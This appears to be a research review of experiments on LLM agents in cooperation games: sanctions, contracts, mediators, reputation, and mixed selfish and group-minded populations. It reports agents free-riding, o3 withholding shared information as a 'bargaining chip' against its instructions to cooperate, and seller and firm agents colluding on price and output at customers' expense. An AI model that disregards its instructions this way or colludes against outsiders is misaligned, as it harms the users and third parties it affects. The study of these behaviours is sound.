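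In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven agents running on the same language model played a game of 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, agents then saw what everyone had contributed and could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away from the agent punished. Unspent tokens counted towards the agent's payoff.

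When nobody punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute gains about 15.4, because contributing them would have returned only 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6. The other six could cancel this gain by spending one punishment token each, which would take 18 tokens from the offender. Each punisher gives up only one token if all six join in, but can still save that token by leaving the punishment to the others.

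The results are below, with figures for people from the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that the design is based on. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
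|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
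| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The four non-reasoning models contributed more than most of the reasoning models and never free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability can undermine cooperation, and o1-mini's written justifications fit this view. In one, it argued that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce contributions, so the best strategy was to contribute nothing. GPT-4o classified the justifications and found a free-riding argument in 28 percent of o1-mini's contribution decisions, compared with 0.1 percent for the steadily cooperative models.

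The description "free-rider" fits o1-mini well, but only one run supports applying it to o1-preview. It doesn't fit o3-mini at medium effort, which always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. Comparing the three o3-mini effort settings is the closest thing to a test of reasoning alone, and average contributions didn't fall with effort but rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and 12.6 tokens. The last figure comes from a single run that also had far more free-riding.

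Payoffs did fall with effort, probably because of punishment. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, agents that contribute $c$ tokens on average would earn $40 + 0.6c$ each. For o3-mini at high effort that is 47.5 tokens, but the agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned with no contributions and no punishment. The 10.5-token shortfall equals about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o, which hardly punished anyone, earned almost exactly what the formula predicts and had the highest payoff.

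These games don't show whether the cooperative models would defend themselves. All seven players in each game were copies of the same model, so GPT-4o and Llama never met a free-rider. Agents could punish a low contribution they had just seen, but because their labels changed each round, they couldn't recognise a repeat offender or build a reputation for retaliating.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the rules for Llama and o1-mini, with one run per variation, and the contrast between the two models persisted. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 reduces what a player loses by contributing, but o1-mini's average contribution dropped to 1.4 tokens. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69 to 46 percent.

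### Punishment that lowers contributions

A later experiment found that the option to punish can reduce cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested smaller, downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, with and without the option of giving up one point to remove three from another player. Among the nine models for which he could compare final-round contributions, the option to punish significantly lowered them in four, by as much as 53 percent of what an agent could give.

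In the median model, at least one agent bought punishment in 97 percent of runs. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, a correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

Punishment may affect models differently from people partly because the two behave differently without it. Human contributions decline without punishment, so punishment has a lot of room to raise them. Seven of Bin Tareaf's eleven models contributed more at the end of the game without punishment than at the beginning, and two of them ended close to the maximum. In such groups, punishment has little free-riding to deter and can hardly raise contributions further. The results also depend on how the game is presented. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered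 Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

Punishment deters only players who take it into account, and some language models' choices seem to depend little on what they will earn. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the public goods games, contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds at every model size. Agents didn't contribute less in the last round, after which nobody could respond to them, even when Teo told them which round it was.

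Bin Tareaf found a starker case in a bargaining game where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. He changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer always got 40 points. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, including offers of 10. The only reasoning model he tested, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, rejected nearly all offers below 40 and accepted those of 40 or more. A model that calculates this way may be more inclined to free-ride, but it is also the kind of player that a credible threat of punishment could influence.

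## Which mechanisms added to a game make cooperation last?

Sanctions protect an agreement only as long as enough players are willing to give up some of their own score to impose them. A game's designer can also add a cooperation mechanism, which is a rule or institution that makes cooperation benefit even players who care only about their own score. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these mechanisms by having the same language models play the same social dilemmas and changing only the mechanism.

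Under one definition, a change to a game counts as a cooperation mechanism only if players can still make every move of the original game and no points come in from outside, which rules out a prize for cooperators. The definition also excludes non-binding talk, because it doesn't change the payoffs. Talk did raise welfare in Welfare Diplomacy, but that game runs for multiple in-game years and has several equilibria, so messages can help players settle on a good one.

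### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns that price minus $2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and rational sellers end up at $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

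The simplest mechanism is repetition. The same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point now. If the partner retaliates and both players defect for the three rounds in which the first defection stays visible, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, so an agent that expects retaliation should cooperate.

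Under a reputation mechanism, players meet new partners every round and can look at each partner's record. Reputation− shows only the partner's own recent games, while Reputation+ also shows the earlier games of the players that partner met, the earlier games of those players' partners, and so on. This history helps players judge whether a defection was an attack on an honest player or punishment of a known cheat. Under Reputation−, they can't reliably tell the two apart, so a player who punishes a cheat may be mistaken for one.

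Mediation lets players hand over their move to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator counts how many players have delegated and plays the same move for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier in the report, with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, a mediator could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other player acts alone, delegating is the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting. This result depends on the mediator's design. One mediator in the paper's sample prompts also cooperates for a lone delegator, which gives the other player an incentive to defect and take the highest payoff.

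Contracting attaches payments to moves. Suppose that both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 3 points:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| First player defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now always yields 3 points, while defecting yields 2 or 1. Cooperation is therefore the dominant move, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Neither player needs to be patient or trust the other. Any payment above 2 points has this effect.

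The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then everyone voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A contract also needed every player's signature to take effect. To justify the signature requirement, Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that payments a player can commit to without the other's consent don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

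### One theorem for all of them

Suppose that a one-round game has a Nash equilibrium $s^*$ and that every player strictly prefers another outcome $a$, so that

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Tewolde and colleagues prove that players can then obtain the payoffs of $a$ in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation, contracting, repetition and Reputation+. For repetition and Reputation+, the proof assumes that another round is likely enough. In the social dilemmas, $a$ is the outcome in which everyone cooperates.

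The proof adapts the grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in $a$ and switches to $s^*$ if anyone deviates. Under contracting, for example, all players propose the same contract, vote only for it, sign it and cooperate. If a different contract wins the vote, they refuse to sign and defect. As with the original grim trigger, the threat is credible because $s^*$ is itself an equilibrium.

The theorem is weaker for the versions that the agents played. With only three rounds of history, repetition and reputation have cooperative Nash equilibria, but the proof no longer shows that the threats behind them are credible. The same is true of Reputation− even with a full history. Always defecting also remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under every mechanism, so this result, like the folk theorem, shows only that cooperation is possible.

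### What the models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they count as two. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1. For repetition, mediation and contracting, they ran every possible line-up of models three times. Across the study, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

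With no added mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it usually free-rode in the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found that reasoning models free-rode more, but in these one-round games the gap had closed because the newer non-reasoning models defected too.

The table shows how far each mechanism moved the group from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (1). The scores for single games come from rescaling the paper's average payoffs.

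| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
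| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracting scores highest overall, but its lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Over the other three games, the two score almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. In the trust game, plain repetition beats both. Both versions of reputation score below the other three mechanisms in every game. Their best results are in the trust game, and they don't help in the traveler's dilemma.

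Mediation was less effective mainly because its weakest users, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was a good one. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Badly designed mediators also made mediation somewhat less effective. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and the rate was roughly 22 percent lower in the other two games.

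Contract proposals also varied in quality. In a sample voting prompt, one of the two contracts charges players for cooperating and pays them for defecting. But a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did, and in most settings at least one proposal won every player's vote. Players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates.

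The overall averages don't show how the contracts divided the gains. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. Under contracting, Qwen averaged 1.78 points and Claude 0.85, less than Claude would have got if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average has a large margin of error (±0.62 points), so a few lopsided contracts may be responsible. Still, contracting rates highly when scored by total points, whereas scoring it by Nash welfare with a fallback of 1 would have revealed Claude's loss.

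### Survival of the better-paid

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Users of AI agents tend to switch to the ones that earn more, and Tewolde and colleagues model this with replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. If $x_i$ is the share of model $i$ and $u_i$ its current average payoff, the standard form of the rule they used is

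$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 u_j}}.$$

The simulation starts with equal shares and applies the rule 1,000 times, so small differences compound. A model that always earns 0.1 points more than a rival gains about 1 percent on it per step, which multiplies its share relative to the rival's by about 22,000 over the whole simulation.

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperates, and the population ends up defecting almost all the time. With repetition, mediation or contracting, cooperation becomes nearly universal. There are no figures for reputation because the simulation needs a fixed payoff for each line-up of players, and under reputation a player's payoff depends on a changing series of partners.

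These scores are impressive, especially for repetition, which needs no outside authority. But the models don't learn during the simulation. The population's score rises because models that handle a mechanism badly are eliminated, so 0.992 is the score of the models that remain. The earlier column is more useful to a designer who has to admit any model.

The simulation also does not test resistance to exploitation in the sense of the earlier sections, because all the candidates were ordinary models and none was built or instructed to profit from cooperators. An exploiter could do well in the early population by taking advantage of its many mistakes, and it is unknown whether the exploiter would then die out. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen began as the second-highest earner and finished second from last, so early success can depend heavily on who else is playing.

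### Are some mechanisms easier to understand?

In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation, but their results differ widely. Emanuel Tewolde, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that this is due to "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new incentives outright, and a mediator reduces the final choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess what it predicts and decide how to respond.

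Three results fit this. Reputation+ contains more useful information than Reputation− but produced less cooperation. Agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 percent of their reputation decisions, far more often than under the other mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma with Reputation−, cooperation fell as the chance of another round rose, from a score of 0.54 at a 70 percent chance to 0.32 at 90 percent, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

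Agents also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. A reputation system cannot work under these conditions, because a selfish player who gains nothing from a clean record has no reason to keep one, so defecting is the sensible response to how the others behave.

Differences in how much trust each mechanism requires would explain the results equally well. A good contract makes cooperation an agent's best move whatever the other players do. Repetition and reputation make it the best move only for an agent that expects the others to reward it, and in a mixed group of models that expectation may be wrong. Agents could therefore struggle to cooperate even if they all understood the rules perfectly. The experiment can't separate this explanation from one based on how hard the rules are to understand, because the mechanisms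 that are easiest to understand also require the least trust.

The ranking of mechanisms nearly reverses in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator and the only danger is that the partner plays safe. Full cooperation pays 5 points. The averages were 4.96 for Reputation−, 4.89 for Reputation+, 4.79 for repetition, 4.71 for mediation and 4.33 for contracting, against 3.67 with no mechanism. Contracting was the only mechanism that failed to solve the game for GPT-4o and Qwen. Reputation evidently can help the models in some games. They may be able to use it when nobody is tempted to cheat, or they may simply cooperate more when told that the game continues.

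Tewolde warns against generalizing the results to whole families of mechanisms, because his team tried only one or two versions of each. Reputation may have done badly because the agents, unlike users of a marketplace rating system, had no way to agree on what counts as a good record. Mediation and contracting may owe much of their success to the voting stage, which lets the group succeed with only one competent proposer. He proposes that designers publish "mechanism cards" listing each mechanism's requirements, theoretical guarantees, tested version and observed failures.

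The comparison also gives contracting and mediation reliable enforcement, which many negotiations lack. A program collects the payments and carries out the mediator's plan, so no one can sign a contract and then refuse to pay. In the toy version of Welfare Diplomacy, a player who attacks in the vulnerable year finishes one point ahead, so a binding fine of two points would remove the incentive to attack. But the actual game doesn't let players transfer points. Where payments are impossible or nobody can enforce them, the relevant rows of the table are repetition and reputation.

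### Signals, formats and signs of similarity

Other experiments from 2026 varied smaller features of a game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied a repeated bidding game in which agents running on Google's Gemini Pro couldn't talk but could signal through their bids. In the two-player case, a resource worth 2 points is divided in proportion to the bids, and each agent's bid is subtracted from its share. If both bid 0.5, neither can gain by changing alone, and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still split the resource equally but each earns 0.9. However, an agent can then earn 1.2 by raising its bid to about 0.35 while its partner stays at 0.1.

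Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit ended up at the equilibrium of 0.5. When given a goal covering all ten rounds and some strategic advice, they lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. In one game, the first agent dropped its bid to 0.1 and the second only to 0.2. The first stayed at 0.1 instead of retaliating, reasoning that its partner hadn't yet seen the low bid and would probably match it.

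Much of the cooperation came from the advice, which told the agents that low bids would benefit everyone, suggested using a low bid as a signal, and recommended punishing an opponent who took advantage. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it can discover one. More surprisingly, with more than two agents, cooperation worked when they could see each individual bid and failed when they could see only the total, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. An agent that sees only the total can't tell who answered its signal or who cheated.

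Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether a stricter message format improves bargaining. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. Giving each agent all of its favourite good yields 400 points in total, whereas splitting both goods equally yields 300. The agents either chatted freely, exchanged offers in a fixed format, or used the fixed format with a program that checked every message and returned any that broke the rules.

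The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Llama models. The format raised the agreement rate to 100 percent, from 93 percent for one model and about 97 percent for the other after correcting for agreements the software missed. Checking the messages also made the outcomes more consistent. The quality of the deals improved less. Llama 4 Scout's deals rose from 76 to 83 percent of the possible total, while those of the smaller Llama 3.1 rose from 75 to 78 percent, hardly better than an equal split. This kind of checker ensures that an offer is valid but cannot ensure that anyone honours it.

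The same study shows that models may not follow a strategy even when theory guarantees that it is a best one. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time, so the difference was visible only in the bids. Replacing the model behind an agent can change how it behaves under the same rules.

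A more speculative mechanism is to tell players how alike they are. If two agents reason the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, which makes mutual cooperation more likely than one-sided defection. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this on nine models and reported effects that varied drastically between them. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. With more than two players, this kind of cooperation became very hard to achieve.

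According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the models responded much the same to random scores as to scores from meaningful comparisons, and tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. An exploiter that could obtain a high score, or merely claim one, would therefore receive cooperation without having to return it.

### When cooperation hurts outsiders

A mechanism that helps agents cooperate may also help them collude against people outside the game. For the traveler's dilemma, one of the benchmark's four social dilemmas, Tewolde and colleagues describe two sellers who compete on price. Full cooperation means that both charge $5, when competition would have driven them to $2. A contract that stops them from undercutting each other counts as a success in the benchmark, but their customers would consider it price-fixing.

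In a second game, Yao and colleagues had two firms choose how much to produce. Each unit earned a profit of 15 minus the firms' total output. Both firms began at the equilibrium of 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers made one firm overproduce, the other responded by raising its own output, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back. Cooperation broke down again in the last round, as backward induction would suggest.

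By the standards of the earlier sections, this is skilled cooperation, with signalling, retaliation and forgiveness. Each firm's profit rises from 25 to about 28.1. But if, as in the usual version of this model, the price is 15 minus total output and production costs nothing, the customers' benefit (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) falls from 50 to about 28.1. The firms together gain 6.25, while the customers lose about 21.9. Yao and colleagues call the firms' result the social optimum because their welfare measure includes only the firms.

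Sellers may not need an added mechanism to keep cooperating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on earlier work by Fish and colleagues in which repeated play was enough for language-model sellers to reach prices above the competitive level. The sellers could not communicate and could only observe each other's prices from round to round.

Detecting collusion is harder when agents can talk. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a planned test of whether non-binding announcements between sellers help them coordinate. The test would compare how often two sellers both make a certain move after both announcing it with how often pairs of sellers both make that move in general. Researchers would still have to check buyers' results to find out whether the coordination hurts them.

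Tewolde and colleagues accept the objection. They recommend caution in using the research and mention that cooperation could lower overall welfare through collusion. In his later account, Tewolde argues that evaluations should establish who benefits and who loses, and he says his team is now studying collusion against third parties, among other questions.

The four mechanisms work with whatever payoffs the players have, and those payoffs don't include outsiders' losses. Requiring every player's signature protects only the players who are asked to sign. A disarmament contract among all seven powers in Welfare Diplomacy would leave no power outside it, whereas the two-player contracts in standard Diplomacy improved the signers' chances at the expense of the other five. An enforcer could refuse to carry out contracts that harm third parties, but it would first need to know who those parties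 are and what they could lose.

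## What happens when agents told to serve the group meet selfish ones?

Cooperation mechanisms change players' incentives but not their goals. People who deploy AI agents can also try to change the goals, by telling their agents to pursue the good of the group. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that fully adopted this goal would cooperate even with a partner who exploits it. Language models may not follow the instruction that literally, though. They might fail to serve the group even among themselves, or serve it only while enough others do.

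### Helping that costs nothing

An instruction to serve the group should be easiest to follow when helping others involves no sacrifice. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) simulates an office in which ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold at the start. A public directory lists which agents have which pieces. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping, but it also gains nothing, because only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 for it. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

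The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as you can. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average. The table shows the results of eight models from 2025 as percentages of that number.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
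| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The last two columns come from an attempt to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, a program made all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the program answered its requests and very badly when its own copies had to. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed.

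The agents' private notes suggest that o3 was unwilling. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39 percent of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although its instructions gave it no reason to bargain.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. It completed half the possible tasks when it made its own requests but only 17 percent when a program made them, and unwillingness can't easily explain that drop. Only 0.1 percent of its notes contained the suspicious phrases, and it still answered 77 percent of the automated requests. But it submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95 percent in normal play, perhaps because the many requests distracted it.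 Even o3 submitted only 43 percent of the tasks it could have finished in the automated version, so the test doesn't isolate willingness to share as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues intended.

Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus would have made little difference to an agent that already wanted the group to earn as much as possible, so o3 evidently had not adopted the goal in its prompt. Spelling out the best policy step by step also helped, and doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

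More capable models did not do reliably better. The correlation between a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and its output was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, but the gap between o3 and the smaller o3-mini shows that greater capability doesn't guarantee more cooperation.

### What models do by default

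Models may also act for the group's benefit without being told to. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is a story with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same choice. The story includes no instruction to care about the rival.

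Fifteen models each played both sides. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time overall and 47 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where rates ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

How often the models chose what was best for the group also depended on the story. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the story, the models reached the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken 10.6 percentage points less often. When they removed the story and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. This helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome 75 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma stories, while it and other recent models almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, which used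 games with neutral labels.

Most of these results come from self-play. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of best outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

A promise to cooperate can also invite exploitation. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. Some prompts included messages or contracts intended to help the players coordinate. Models often went straight when told that the other player would swerve. Because both sides reasoned this way, crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

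### Writing strategies for a crowd

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, put agents with group-minded instructions and agents with selfish instructions into the same games. Their motivating example was AI assistants that share an online service. Each assistant helps its own user most by using the service heavily, but if they all do so, it slows down for everyone. The assistants don't know each other and can't communicate.

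The researchers used three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They prompted each model for either a Collective or a Selfish strategy, which the model first described in words and then turned into a program. To avoid depending on one word, they used four adjectives for each instruction, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish. They collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in all. The programs run without calling the model again, which made it practical to test groups of up to 256 players.

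Every game lasts 20 rounds. After each round, players learn how many of the others cooperated but not which ones.

In the public goods game, each player has one point to contribute or keep. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. If $n_c$ of the $n$ players contribute, player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{2n_c}{n} + d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if player $i$ defects by keeping the point and 0 otherwise. In a group of four, everyone earns 2 if all contribute. A lone defector earns 2.5 and leaves the other three with 1.5 each. If all four defect, they get 1 each.

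The second game is about preventing a disaster. If at least half the players contribute, everyone receives 2 points. Players who don't contribute keep an extra point whether or not the group succeeds. The group does best when exactly half contribute, because any further contribution is wasted. In the third game, players harvest a common resource, and a greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one. A full stock grows back completely after every round if all players are restrained, but if all are greedy in even one round, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

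Willis and colleagues measured welfare as the total payoff, rescaled so that 0 percent is the worst possible total and 100 percent is the best. This measure doesn't show how the Collective and Selfish players divided the total.

The same instruction produced very different strategies depending on the model. The researchers ran the programs against every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a four-player, seven-round game. In the public goods game, Claude's Collective strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time, GPT's 67 percent and Gemini's 39 percent. The Selfish strategies cooperated between 8 and 14 percent of the time. On average, Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while the closest rule for Claude and GPT required just one cooperator.

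A single adjective could also greatly affect the models' strategies. In the common-resource game, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to the Selfish set than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". The models may have read "collective" as describing the game rather than telling them whose welfare to protect.

### How the selfish minority becomes a majority problem

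In the public goods game, welfare fell as the share of Selfish players grew, and for Claude and GPT it collapsed when only about 40 percent of players were Collective. GPT's most typical Collective strategy shows how this can happen. It cooperates in the first round, and then only if at least half the group, including itself, cooperated in the previous round.

Suppose 30 players in a group of 64 follow this rule and the other 34 start by defecting. The 30 who cooperate in the first round are two short of half the group, so they all stop. Since each is waiting for the others, they never start again. Two more Collective players would have kept all 32 cooperating until the end. Real groups contained many rules, which is presumably why the collapse happened nearer to 40 percent than to 50.

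This rule protects its users quite well, because selfish players can exploit them for only one round. In a two-player game, it would also be a good deterrent, since a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected. In a larger group, stopping hurts the other cooperators as much as the defector. The Sanctioning Agents that Kramár and colleagues built for Diplomacy could retaliate against a specific player because they knew who had broken the contract. Agents using this rule know only that somebody defected, so they can't single out the defector for punishment.

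Gemini's groups kept fairly high welfare in the public goods game even when every player was Selfish, because many of its Selfish strategies begin by cooperating. All-Selfish groups of GPT agents came close to the worst possible result. In the common-resource game, Gemini's groups of four did well with any mixture of Selfish and Collective players, but a group of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when every player was Collective. Collective groups of Claude or GPT agents preserved the resource at every group size.

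In the disaster game, the best results came when roughly half the players were Collective. Welfare was high once the Collective share reached about 40 percent with Claude, 45 percent with GPT and 50 percent with Gemini. When the share was much higher, too many players contributed after the group had already reached the threshold. Agents told to serve the group can therefore waste its resources if they can't coordinate who contributes.

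### When users copy whoever earns more

So far the researchers had fixed the share of selfish agents. In practice, users might choose a different model or instruction after seeing that somebody else's assistant earns more. Willis and colleagues simulated this with a population of 512 users, each of whom starts with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, each user's agent plays at least four games with randomly chosen others. The user then looks at one random peer and copies that peer's model and instruction with probability

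$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_j-f_i)}},$$

where $f_i$ is the user's own payoff and $f_j$ the peer's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two payoffs are equal, the user copies half the time. Even the largest possible gap raises this only to 73 percent, so success has a weak influence in any one generation. The simulation runs for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes of model or instruction. The averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs were as follows.

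| Game | Groups of 4: Collective agents | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective agents | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish agents dominated the large groups in all three games. In small groups, welfare stayed much higher, and Collective agents remained common in two of the games.

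The surviving Collective agents weren't necessarily cooperating. In the public goods game, the rescaled welfare is the share of moves that are cooperative, because each contribution adds one point to the group's total. In groups of 64, 11 percent of the agents were Collective but only 4 percent of all moves were cooperative, so the Collective agents must have defected most of the time. In groups of four, 40 percent of the agents were Collective but 65 percent of moves were cooperative, so the selfish agents must have cooperated in at least roughly four in ten of their moves.

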